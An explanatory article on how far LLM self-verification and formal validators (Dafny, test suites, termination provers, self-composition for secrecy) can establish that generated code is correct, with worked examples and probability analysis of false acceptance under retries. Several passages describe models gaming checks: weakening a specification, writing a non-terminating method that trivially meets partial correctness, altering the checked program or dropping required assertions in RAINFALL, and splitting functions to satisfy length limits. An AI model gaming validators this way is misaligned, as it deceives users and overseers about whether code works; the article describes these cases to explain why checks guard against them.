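# Limits of LLM self-verification against formal validators for generated code

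## The loop between a language model and a validator

Code written by a large language model may look right and still do the wrong thing, so it needs some check before anyone relies on it. In self-verification, the model reads its own output and judges whether it is correct. A validator is a program, not a language model, that accepts or rejects the code by fixed rules. Compilers and test suites are validators, and so are formal verifiers, which try to prove that code has a stated property for every possible input. The check usually sits inside a loop, so that the model tries again after a rejection. The choice of check largely determines what the loop can establish about the finished code.

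Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that startups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence, and laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use AI systems to verify software. This work takes human experts years, but the new systems might do it in hours or days. Metz says the motive is security, because leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly.

### How the loop runs

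The loop begins with a task, which may be a request in ordinary language, a formal statement of what the code must do, or both. The model writes a candidate, and a judge, meaning whatever can accept or reject it, examines it. If the judge accepts the candidate, the loop stops and the candidate becomes the result. If the judge rejects it, the judge returns feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a written criticism. The model then writes a revised candidate with that feedback added to its input. The loop may never produce an accepted candidate, so it also has a limit on attempts, time or money. When it reaches that limit, it stops, and the user has only code that the judge never accepted.

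Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built such a loop to train models by rewarding them for verified programs. The model has 20 turns and takes one action in each. It can run the verifier on its candidate, execute the candidate on an input, audit the candidate for forbidden changes, or submit it as an answer. In some tasks it can also ask a second model for help with the proof. When a candidate fails verification, the verifier's output lists each unproved claim with its type, its location in the code and an error message. A run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure to verify. The episode ends when the model submits a candidate that verifies, signals that it is done, or runs out of turns. The score is based on the environment's record of the verifier's output, never on the model's own account, so the model gains nothing by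 claiming success.

In a self-verification loop, the same model writes the code and judges it, with no external check. If the model misreads the task, both the code and the judgement can be wrong. Its feedback may also report a fault that does not exist or overlook one that does. Such a loop could still work well, because a mistake may be easier to spot in finished code than to avoid while writing it. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

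Many coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) fall between these two designs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, for instance by running tests. But according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar design. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the output of each tool goes back to the model, and this repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user.

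A test suite can therefore run many times in such a loop without determining whether the code is accepted. The model uses the test results as evidence, but it decides whether it ran the relevant tests and whether a remaining failure matters. For the validator to determine acceptance, something outside the model has to block the code until the validator accepts it.

### Kinds of validator

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker, often part of the compiler, rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as dividing a number by a word. Passing these checks is little evidence that a program behaves correctly. *Static Analysis in Industry*, a set of University of Washington course slides, distinguishes illegal programs, which produce compiler errors, from buggy ones. A static analyser also examines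 code without running it, and looks for likely faults such as sections that can never run.

A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) distinguishes testing, which samples executions, from formal verification, which must establish a property for all executions that the program's formal model allows.

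Formal verifiers include Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), Verus for Rust programs, and Nagini for Python programs. Each turns a program and a specification of what it must do into proof obligations, logical claims that must all hold for the program to pass. It then gives these claims to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides logical formulas about things such as integers and arrays (Dafny uses Z3). The solver needs no guidance when it succeeds, but it can fail to prove a true claim or run out of time. According to the Dafny documentation, a program that verifies once may fail or time out after a small edit or a change of Dafny version or platform.

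In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a model writes out the proof, and a small component called the kernel mechanically checks whether it is valid. According to Tan, automation makes proofs quicker to produce but narrows what they can express, while an interactive system is slower but allows a wider range of reasoning. A language model working with Dafny therefore mostly has to supply short hints alongside the code, whereas with Lean it has to search for the proof itself, choosing lemmas and steps while the system reports what remains to be proved.

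### How a judge can be wrong

A checker can make two mistakes: accepting a wrong candidate (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, illustrates both with a bank that lets fraudulent card payments through and then blocks a traveller's honest one. He calls a checker sound if it rejects all violations and complete if it accepts everything desirable. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bank could refuse every payment to be sound about fraud or approve every payment to be complete. Meyer notes that achieving both is impossible for all sufficiently interesting problems about programs.

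Soundness and completeness are relative to a stated property. In Meyer's example, a tool wrongly labels reachable code as unreachable. If the tool advises programmers on style, the result is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake removes code the program needs, and the tool is unsound.

A validator is sound if it never accepts generated code that violates the property it checks, and complete if it never rejects code that satisfies that property. Whether an acceptance is false, however, depends on what the user wanted, so a sound validator can still produce false acceptances when the property it checks doesn't cover everything the user wanted.

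A false acceptance ends the loop, so no later turn can correct the mistake. A false rejection uses at least one turn of the budget and may also lead the model to change correct code.

### A worked example: the method Find

Ma and colleagues use a small Dafny method called Find to show what a verified program consists of. Given an array of integers *a* and an integer *x*, Find returns the first position (counting from zero) at which *x* occurs, or the length of the array if *x* does not occur. A model's first candidate might be the following.

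```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length                     // bounds
  ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == x             // match
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x   // no earlier match
{
  n := 0;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length
  {
    if a[n] == x { return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Each is a postcondition, which must hold when the method returns. The bounds postcondition keeps the result between zero and the length of the array. The match postcondition requires that a result below the length point at an element equal to *x* (the arrow means "implies"). The last postcondition requires that *x* not occur before the returned position. Together they allow exactly one result for each array and *x*.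 A specification can also contain preconditions, which the caller must satisfy before the method runs, but Find has none.

The implementation is the code that runs. It starts at position zero, returns if the current element equals *x*, and otherwise moves to the next one.

The "invariant" line is a proof annotation, which helps the verifier connect the implementation to the specification and has no effect on what the program computes. Loops need such annotations because a loop may run any number of times, and the verifier cannot check each possibility separately. Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* defines a loop invariant as an expression that holds on entering the loop and after every execution of its body. Dafny proves that the invariant holds at the start and that one pass through the body preserves it. For the code after the loop, Dafny relies only on the invariant and the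 fact that the loop condition is now false, so an annotation must state anything else the proof needs to know about the loop.

Tan points out that the code, the specification and the proof can each fail independently. Code may compile but violate the intent, a specification may require so little that it is easy to verify, and a proof may fail even though the code and specification are nearly right. In Ma and colleagues' loop, the specification comes with the task and the model must return it unchanged. Otherwise, the model could get its code accepted by weakening the specification.

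Dafny derives proof obligations from the candidate above and proves most of them. The bounds invariant is true at the start and stays true, every array access is within range, and the loop terminates. The bounds and match postconditions follow at both the return inside the loop and the normal exit at the end, but the "no earlier match" postcondition does not follow at either. For example, if the array is [7, 3] and *x* is 7, the bounds invariant alone allows the loop to finish with *n* equal to 2, having passed over the 7. No execution of the code does this, since it would return at position zero, but no annotation records that fact. Dafny therefore rejects the candidate, reports that a postcondition "could not be proved on this return path", and points to that postcondition.

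The feedback goes back to the model, which adds one line below the existing invariant:

```
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x
```

The invariant is that no element before the current position equals *x*. It holds at the start because there are no earlier elements. Each pass preserves it because the code moves on only after finding that the current element differs from *x*. At both of the method's exits, the invariant is exactly the missing postcondition. Dafny accepts the second candidate, which ends the loop between the model and the validator.

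Koenig and Leino report the same sequence in their Dafny guide for a closely related method that returns −1 when the value is absent. Without loop invariants, Dafny rejects one of the postconditions. Adding the invariant about earlier elements then causes a new index-out-of-range error, and the method verifies only after the bounds invariant is added too.

The candidate program that Dafny rejected was correct. It met all three postconditions, and its executable code was identical to the code Dafny accepted one turn later. Dafny rejected it because the verifier is incomplete and could not prove a true claim without help.

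An incorrect program can produce the same error message. Suppose the model's code just sets *n* to the length of the array, so that Find always reports *x* as absent. The bounds and match postconditions hold, but the "no earlier match" postcondition fails, and Dafny again reports an error for that postcondition. In their Dafny guide, Koenig and Leino write that verification errors have two main causes, either that the code conflicts with the specification or that the tool is not clever enough to complete the proof, and they acknowledge that telling these apart can be difficult. The model has to decide which cause applies each time Dafny rejects a program. If it guesses wrong, it may rewrite correct code or keep adding annotations to a program that no annotation can fix.

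A test suite, by contrast, accepts the correct program at once, with or without invariants, provided that its expected results are right. It rejects the program that always reports *x* as absent as soon as one test searches for a value that is present. But a version that searches from the far end and returns the last match would pass every test in which *x* occurs at most once, so a suite that contains no array with duplicates would falsely accept it.

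False rejections also turn up in logged runs. Ma and colleagues print an episode in which a model has to annotate a method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The code is correct and the model may not alter it, but Dafny rejects the first three attempts. The first includes a false invariant, that the running count never exceeds one. The second replaces this with a true invariant that links the count to the returned answer, and the third adds a true assertion about the count over the whole array, so neither contains a false annotation. On the fourth attempt, the model states that the slice of the array up to its full length is the same as the array, and the program verifies. The episode shows that a model can get past such rejections, though a single printed run doesn't show how often it does.

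### What an acceptance leaves open

Find is short enough to check by eye, but with longer programs the user has to rely on the verdict of the model or validator, and so needs to know whether that verdict is reliable. For self-verification, this requires measuring how often a model approves its own wrong code or rejects its own correct code. A validator's reliability depends partly on what it can prove in principle and partly on whether it has bugs.

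A reliable validator may still be checking the wrong property. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) write that verification results are only as trustworthy as the specification behind them. In an example from the Dafny guide, the only postcondition for an absolute-value method is that the result must not be negative, so a method that always returns zero verifies. Someone has to decide what the code should guarantee and state it formally, and no proof obligation checks whether that statement matches what the user wants.

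A validator's result may not hold outside the part of the program it checked. Dafny programs can be compiled to languages such as Java and Python, where unverified code may call them. If a caller doesn't handle the case where the value is absent and uses Find's result directly as an array index, it will read past the end of the array even though Find met its specification. The proof may also cover different code from the code people will run. In one benchmark that Ma and colleagues use, the verifier checks a separate Nagini program that captures the behaviour a software project needs, while the project's own tests check the actual change.

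## Which properties a validator can express and decide

Dafny rejected the correct first version of Find because it could not complete the proof without a hint. Better proof search would remove that rejection and many like it. But by a theorem about what validators can decide, no automatic validator for a general-purpose language can avoid all such rejections without accepting some wrong programs. Whether a validator can express a requirement is a separate question, because some requirements compare several runs of a program and others concern properties, such as running time, that the program's text does not mention.

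### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program concern its text, such as whether it contains a loop, and a validator can check them by inspecting that text. Others concern its behaviour, such as whether it returns zero for every input. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no mechanical procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, and he described the result as the absence of any "effective general method" for deciding from a program whether its set has the property.

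The usual proof starts from an older result of Alan Turing's, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and then does the opposite of the prediction.) Now suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns zero for every input. Given any program M and any input w, one could write this method and submit it to the checker:

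```
method Combined(x: int) returns (r: int)
{
  Run(M, w);     // simulate M on input w and discard the result
  r := 0;
}
```

If M stops on w, Combined returns zero for every *x*. If M runs forever, Combined never returns. The checker's answer about Combined would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no procedure can do in general. For other properties of behaviour, one replaces the last line with a suitable program. Rice's own construction is similar. From an arbitrary program, he builds another that lists one chosen set of numbers if the original never produces a value and a different set if it does.

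Meeting the three postconditions of Find is a property of this kind, because some programs meet them and others do not. So a fully automatic validator that always gives an answer and handles every program in a general-purpose language must accept some incorrect programs or reject some correct ones. It must make infinitely many such mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a lookup table and obtain the impossible checker. The limit also applies to self-verification, because a language model that judges code is itself a computation.

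The theorem doesn't show how often the limit matters in practice, which can only be measured. The method Combined is contrived, and Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. A validator could err on infinitely many programs and still be right about nearly all the ones people write.

### Four ways to live with the limit

A validator can bound its search. A bounded model checker examines every execution up to a fixed length, such as 100 passes through each loop. It can always reach an answer, but it accepts a program that first goes wrong on pass 101. Similarly, a test suite can give an answer but miss errors, because it checks only selected inputs.

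A validator can also reject any code for which it cannot establish the required property. Type checkers and formal verifiers do this, which keeps them sound for the properties they check, but they also reject some code that satisfies those properties. Some tools distinguish "violated" from "unknown". Although both verdicts reject the code, the distinction helps a model choose whether to change its code or its annotations.

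Restricting the language helps only if the restriction is severe. If a program can reach only a fixed, finite number of states, a validator can in principle examine them all. Guaranteed termination is not enough, since Rice showed that his result still holds for programs that finish on every input. He added that a further restriction to the primitive recursive functions does not help. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute with loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. Every program in such a language terminates, but general questions about what the programs produce remain undecidable.

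The remaining option is for the validator to require a proof along with the program. Checking a written proof step by step always terminates, however complicated the program is. The language model that submits the code must then do much of the hard work of finding the proof. It may fail, in which case the validator rejects the code rather than accepting an unproved claim.

Some correct programs have no proof of correctness in a given proof system. If every program that never returns a wrong result had a proof of that fact, one could search through all possible proofs while also searching through all inputs for a wrong result. One of the searches would always succeed, so together they would decide correctness for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. A stronger proof system may cover more programs, but the same argument applies to it.

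### Safety, liveness and correctness

Properties fall into classes that require different kinds of evidence. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of program states (a finished execution repeats its last state forever). A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

A safety property rules out some bad event. Whenever an execution violates it, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the damage. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This code breaks it on the last line:

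```
data := ReadFile("accounts.txt");
total := Sum(data);
Send(server, total);     // the violation happens here
```

One failing run is enough to refute a safety property, so tests and runtime monitors are well suited to finding violations. Passing runs prove the property only if they cover every possible execution. A general proof uses an invariant, as in Hoare's proof of the program Find.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define it by the condition that every partial execution can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. One of their examples is guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response. The server below lacks this property:

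```
while true {
  r := NextRequest();
  if r.valid { Reply(r); }     // an invalid request never gets a reply
}
```

Watching a server for an hour cannot refute the requirement that it eventually answers every request, because a missing reply might still come. A test with a 60-second limit checks a stricter requirement, that each reply arrives within 60 seconds. This is a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment. It may be more useful in practice, but it can reject a slow server that always replies eventually.

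Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense combines a safety property with a liveness property. The correctness of an ordinary method divides in this way. Partial correctness means that the method never returns with its postcondition false, and it is a safety property. Termination is a liveness property. Total correctness requires both. The difference matters for a method such as this one:

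```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
{
  while true { }
}
```

The method never returns, so it never returns a wrong answer, which makes it partially correct for this postcondition and any other. A model could therefore satisfy any partial-correctness check without solving the task. Dafny prevents this for Find by also requiring a proof that the loop terminates.

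### Proving that a loop ends

The standard way to prove termination is to find a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. Consider a loop that counts *x* down to zero:

```
while x > 0 {
  x := x - 1;
}
```

A ranking function assigns a number to each program state. The number must be at least zero whenever a pass through the loop begins, and each pass must lower it. For this loop, *x* itself works because it is a whole number, is positive when a pass begins, and drops by one with each pass. If *x* starts at 5, the loop can run at most five times.

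The ranking function is often less obvious. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop, in which *x* and *y* can start at any whole number:

```
while x > 0 {
  x := x - y;
  y := y + 1;
}
```

If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, *x* then takes the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. Because *x* rises at first, it cannot serve as the ranking function. No formula of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* can either. Each pass lowers such a formula by *ay* − *b*. If *a* is not zero, that amount is negative for some values of *y*, so the formula rises. If *a* is zero, the formula falls on each pass only when *b* is negative. It then drops below zero once *y* is large enough, and a large *x* can keep the loop running after that.

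The pair (−*y*, *x*) solves the problem in two phases. While −*y* is at least zero, it falls by one on each pass. Once −*y* is negative, *y* is positive, so each pass lowers *x* until the loop stops.

A ranking function lets a verifier prove termination without reasoning about infinite runs. The verifier only has to confirm that every pass through the loop lowers the function's value and respects its lower bound, which is a safety check. According to Li and colleagues, every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, so the difficulty is finding one. Conventional tools search within fixed templates, such as linear formulas.

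Li and colleagues built RAINFALL, a system in which a language model proposes the ranking function and symbolic tools check it. RAINFALL marks four places in a C program where the model adds code to record the ranking value before and after each pass through the loop, and assertions that the value meets the required conditions. RAINFALL then compares the rest of the program with the original, checks that no required assertion is missing, and passes the result to UAutomizer, a symbolic verifier that looks for an execution that violates an assertion.

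The two-phase loop shows why all these checks are necessary. In one candidate, the model changed *x* − *y* to *x* − 1, which made *x* a valid ranking function for the wrong program. Another candidate omitted the requirement that *x* fall during the second phase, so a loop that runs forever could satisfy the remaining assertions. When the model proposed *x* − 2 as the second component, UAutomizer returned a counterexample starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The model's next candidate used (−*y*, *x*) and passed.

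RAINFALL, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 (93%) of 358 terminating C programs. UAutomizer alone proved 283, and PROTON, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition SV-COMP, proved 311. The model's first answers produced 302 of RAINFALL's proofs, and revisions after feedback produced the other 31. On the 170 programs in one of the two test collections, RAINFALL proved 161 with detailed feedback and 155 when the feedback indicated only that the candidate had failed.

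Li and colleagues examined the nine failures in that collection. For five of the programs, UAutomizer could not verify the model's candidates within 60 seconds. With 600 seconds, it verified candidates for three of the five, so the model had found valid ranking functions for those three and the time limit had caused false rejections.

Termination is undecidable in general, but these results show that a model and a verifier can settle most cases in one collection of small programs. Because every program in the collection terminates, the 93% measures only how often the system avoids a false rejection. The soundness of the checks protects it against false acceptance. The method handles programs with a single loop, and the proofs ignore integer overflow, which can change how a real C program behaves. The model may have seen some of these public benchmarks in training, although Li and colleagues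 know of no public benchmark that contains the assertions their system uses.

### Secrecy and other comparisons between runs

Safety and liveness both judge executions one at a time, and some requirements do not fit that form. Non-interference is a standard definition of secrecy. In the formulation of Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, the public outputs of a program must not depend on its secret inputs. Three small methods show why no check of single runs can establish this:

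```
method A(secret: int) returns (out: int) { out := 1; }

method B(secret: int) returns (out: int) { out := 0; }

method C(secret: int) returns (out: int)
{
  if secret > 100 { out := 1; } else { out := 0; }
}
```

Here, a run is a secret input paired with a public output. A and B reveal nothing about the secret, so a rule that judges each run separately must allow all their runs. But every run of C is identical to a run of A or B. For example, C behaves like A when the secret is 150 and like B when it is 50. The rule must therefore also allow C, even though C reveals whether the secret exceeds 100.

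Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a program's executions. Non-interference is a hyperproperty because whether one execution is acceptable depends on the program's other executions.

Barthe and colleagues turn the comparison into an ordinary verification task by self-composition. The program runs twice, with separate variables for each copy. The public inputs are equal in both copies and the secrets may differ, and the verifier has to prove that the public outputs agree. Since C has no public inputs, its self-composition is short:

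```
method TwoRunsOfC(secret1: int, secret2: int)
  returns (out1: int, out2: int)
  ensures out1 == out2
{
  if secret1 > 100 { out1 := 1; } else { out1 := 0; }
  if secret2 > 100 { out2 := 1; } else { out2 := 0; }
}
```

A single run of this method runs C twice, so the leak now violates a postcondition. The secrets 150 and 50 give outputs 1 and 0, so a verifier rejects the method. It would accept the method if both copies of C were replaced with copies of A.

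This version runs one copy after the other. Clarkson and Schneider also define a parallel version, in which both copies advance side by side. They proved that if at most *k* finite runs are always enough to expose a violation of a hyperproperty, then checking it amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the program running in parallel. Existing tools for safety properties can therefore check such hyperproperties too. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies self-composition to TLA, a logic whose tools engineers already use to verify high-level designs of industrial systems.

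Self-composition gives up the speed of simpler checks in exchange for precision. Many secrecy checkers use a type system that tracks where secret values flow. As Barthe and colleagues point out, such a system rejects this harmless fragment:

```
out := secret;
out := 0;
```

The final output is always zero, so two copies always agree and self-composition accepts the fragment. But the resulting verification problem is often undecidable, whereas type checking is automatic. A model that writes secret-handling code for a two-copy check may therefore have to supply invariants that relate the two copies.

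A two-copy check of partial correctness also misses leaks through nontermination, because it compares outputs only when both copies finish. A method that returns zero for small secrets and loops forever for large ones passes the check, yet an observer who sees it hang learns that the secret is large. Proving that the method always terminates would rule out this kind of leak.

For some hyperproperties, no fixed number of copies is enough. Clarkson and Schneider consider the requirement that the mean response time over all executions be at most one second. A few slow runs cannot refute it, because many fast ones may bring the mean back down. Their paper offers no complete verification method for hyperproperties in general.

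Clarkson and Schneider also show that code can follow a permissive specification and still leak a secret. In their example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit follows the specification but reveals the secret. A model could write it and prove that it meets the functional specification. To exclude it, someone has to state secrecy as a separate requirement and check it on the finished code.

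### Properties that need a further model

A formal verifier reasons about a mathematical model of a program. In the model that Dafny uses for Find, there are integers and arrays but no clock. A password check shows what such a model can leave out:

```
method Match(password: array<int>, guess: array<int>)
  returns (ok: bool)
  requires password.Length == guess.Length
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < guess.Length {
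    if guess[i] != password[i] { return false; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The password-checking method returns the right answer for every guess, but it stops at the first mismatch. Its running time therefore shows how many leading characters are correct, and an attacker can find the password one character at a time. A programmer can state the missing requirement by adding a counter that increases on every pass, then using a two-copy check to verify that the counter reaches the same value for every password of a given length. Clarkson and Schneider leave the contents of a state open so that it can include timing. *Decomposition Instead of Self-composition for Proving the Absence of Timing Channels* (Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2017) presents another proof method, which divides up a program's executions instead of pairing them.

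A step counter only approximates running time. Two runs with equal counts can take different times if the data is in the processor's cache for only one of them, and the compiler may rearrange the code after the proof. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, most programming languages give programmers no way to require constant-time execution, and until recently developers had to use dangerous inline assembly to get it. The firm has since built extensions to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, that preserve constant-time execution during compilation.

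Memory use requires a similar addition, such as a running total of allocated space with an upper limit. No server can guarantee a response over a network that may drop every message, so a proof that the server will respond must assume that some messages eventually arrive. Proofs about hardware rely on a description of the processor, and the validator cannot confirm that the physical chip matches it. Faults in runtimes and proof kernels can also undermine a result that is correct in the model.

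Even integers can be modelled in more than one way. Trail of Bits asked three leading language models to translate a one-line C function that returns *n* + 1 into Python, and all three produced the same obvious translation. Python integers grow as needed, but in C the behaviour is undefined when the result exceeds the largest value of the type, so the program might wrap around or crash. A proof that assumes unbounded integers therefore holds for the Python function on every input, but for the C function only where no overflow occurs.

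### Requirements that nobody has stated formally

Trail of Bits also points out that an exact Python translation of the C code depends on what the programmer expected to happen on overflow, which the code does not record. Requests in ordinary language leave more unspecified. For "fix the authentication bug", the firm lists unanswered questions such as what the bug is, what a fix would look like and which security properties it must preserve. A validator can help only after someone has turned the answers into a test or a formal statement.

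A repair to Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code, shows the danger of checking whatever property is easiest to state instead of what the user wants. After the tool crashed for a user, Anthropic's model Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it. The new code satisfied the property "the program does not crash", but the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The original function had been correct. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a filesystem that ignores the difference.

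Existing tests record some of the developers' intent, and language models can help to generalise it. Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FlyCatcher*, describe a hypothetical bug in ZooKeeper, a widely used distributed system, where a method that should return a node's children always returns an empty set. ZooKeeper's test suite does not detect the bug. One test calls the method, but only when the node has no children, so an empty set is correct. FlyCatcher uses a language model to turn such a test into a runtime checker, which can keep its own record of the children added and removed and compare it with what the method returns.

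FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four Java systems. Souza and colleagues ran them against tests that FlyCatcher had not used and found 300 of the checkers correct. About a tenth failed, and the rest passed only a finite set of tests, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a comparison with the developers' full intent. FlyCatcher reduces the work of writing properties, but it can also introduce wrong ones.

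People usually assess usability and maintainability through measurable substitutes. A validator can enforce a minimum contrast between text and background, but users may still not find the right button. It can limit function length, but a model can comply by splitting one clear function into ten obscure ones. Passing such a check is evidence that the code meets the substitute criterion. How well that predicts usability or maintainability is an empirical question about users and programmers.

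### What each kind of validator covers

The table compares the main kinds of validator on the assumption that each one works as designed.

| Validator | Inputs it covers | Properties it can state | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | All | Rules of the language, including the kinds of value each operation takes | The program obeys those rules | Most errors in behaviour |
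| Static analyser | Often all, by approximation | A set list of likely faults | The tool found none of the faults on its list | Faults outside the list and, in an unsound tool, some on it |
| Test suite | The chosen inputs | Expected results, and comparisons between chosen runs | The code gave the expected results on those inputs | Errors on any other input |
| Runtime checker | Inputs that occur while it is active | Mainly safety properties | No violation has occurred so far | Violations in later runs, and good events that never happen |
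| Bounded model checker | All, up to a fixed size or number of steps | Mainly safety properties | No violation exists within the bound | Violations beyond the bound |
| Termination prover | All that its model allows | Termination | Every run in the model ends | Wrong results, and effects such as overflow that the model omits |
| Formal verifier | All that meet the preconditions | Postconditions, invariants and, in tools such as Dafny, termination | The code meets its specification for all those inputs | Anything the specification or the model omits |
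| Formal verifier applied to two copies | All pairs of runs with equal public inputs | Secrecy and other comparisons of two runs | No pair of finished runs violates the requirement | Leaks through timing or non-termination, unless someone adds them to the check |
| Proof assistant | All that the theorem covers | Anything its logic can express, including hyperproperties | The proof of the stated theorem is valid | Differences between the theorem and the user's intent, or between the model and the machine |

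## What acceptance by an imperfect validator proves

How confident we can be that an accepted program is correct depends on how often the validator accepts wrong programs and how often the model writes correct ones.

### The probability that accepted code is right

Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is right before any check. Let *t* be the chance that the validator accepts a right candidate, and *f* the false acceptance rate, meaning the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is right and passes with probability *pt*, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that accepted code is right is therefore

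*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the validator accepts all correct code and 5% of wrong code. If *p* is 30%, then 300 of every 1,000 candidates are correct and all of them pass, along with 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 90% of accepted code is correct. If *p* is 1%, only 10 candidates are correct and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones pass, so about 17% of accepted code is correct. The validator has the same error rates in both cases, but the harder problem gives it far more wrong code for each correct candidate.

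Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 20 here. This ratio helps judge a change to a test suite, because new tests can affect both *t* and *f*. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests to programming problems used for training. The false acceptance rate fell on 120 of the 257 problems, but on 134 the stricter tests also rejected some solutions previously classed as correct. A few of those rejections fixed earlier labelling mistakes. If *f* falls from 5% to 2% while *t* falls from 100% to 80%, the ratio doubles to 40, so acceptance by the stricter suite is better evidence even though the suite rejects a fifth of the correct code.

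Tests that a model writes may have wrong expected results, so passing them can mean very little. Under simplified assumptions, *CVeDRL* (2026) derives that passing a generated test raises the probability that the program is correct only if the chance that the test is valid exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. With 60% coverage, more than 62.5% of the tests must be valid.

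A second validator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. If two validators each independently accept 5% of wrong code, only 0.25% of wrong code passes both, and at *p* = 1% accepted code is right about 80% of the time instead of 17%. Running the same deterministic test suite twice adds nothing, and a second suite that misses the same edge case as the first adds little.

### Retrying until something passes

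Suppose a model makes fresh attempts at one problem until the validator accepts one. If *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same, the accepted program is no more likely to be right on the tenth attempt than on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending with a right program within *N* attempts:

(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

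Here *s* is the chance that any one attempt passes. The factor on the right is the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes, which approaches 100% as *N* grows. The factor on the left is the probability from the previous section, and the product can never exceed it. For a problem with *p* = 1%, 100 attempts with a perfect validator would produce a correct program 63% of the time. With *f* = 5%, they would do so only 17% of the time, and further attempts would hardly change that.

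When a set mixes easy and hard problems, retrying also makes the average accepted program less reliable. For example, a set might contain 1,000 easy problems with *p* = 50% and 1,000 hard ones with *p* = 1%, with *t* still at 100% and *f* still at 5%.

| | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted code that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, one attempt | 500 | 25 | 95% |
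| Hard problems, one attempt | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| All problems, one attempt | 510 | about 75 | 87% |
| Easy problems, retried until something passes | 952 | 48 | 95% |
| Hard problems, retried until something passes | 168 | 832 | 17% |
| All problems, retried until something passes | 1,120 | 880 | 56% |

Retrying doesn't change the share of correct code within each group, but it changes the mix of accepted programs. Few hard problems have an accepted program after one attempt, but all of them do after enough retries. The number of correct programs more than doubles, while the number of wrong ones grows almost twelvefold.

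The attempt number is therefore evidence of whether the code is correct. In this example, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time, and one that passes on the fifth is correct only about 45% of the time, because most problems that reach a fifth attempt are hard. A user who sees only the final program and a passing verdict doesn't have this evidence.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) simulated such a loop on 140 competition programming problems. The attempts were stored Llama-3-8B outputs from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling that warned that unit tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code. For 91% of the problems, no stored attempt was correct. Bae allowed an average of 16 attempts per problem and added validator errors at chosen rates.

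With an error-free validator, the loop solved 5.6% of the problems. With *f* = 1%, it solved 5.8% and accepted a wrong program for another 16.6%. With *f* = 5%, it solved 5.1% and accepted a wrong program for 78.5%, so only about 6% of its accepted programs were right.

False rejections did much less damage. When the validator rejected 20% of correct code and accepted no incorrect code, the loop still solved 5.1% of the problems, since it only had to make another attempt after each rejection. But Bae's simulation applies the same *f* to every problem, while real test suites vary widely between problems.

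### How feedback changes the calculation

These results assume that attempts at a given problem are independent and have the same *p*, *t* and *f*. This assumption is reasonable when the model starts again from the same prompt each time. It does not apply to loops in which the model revises its code after reading an error message, and Bae excludes these from his analysis.

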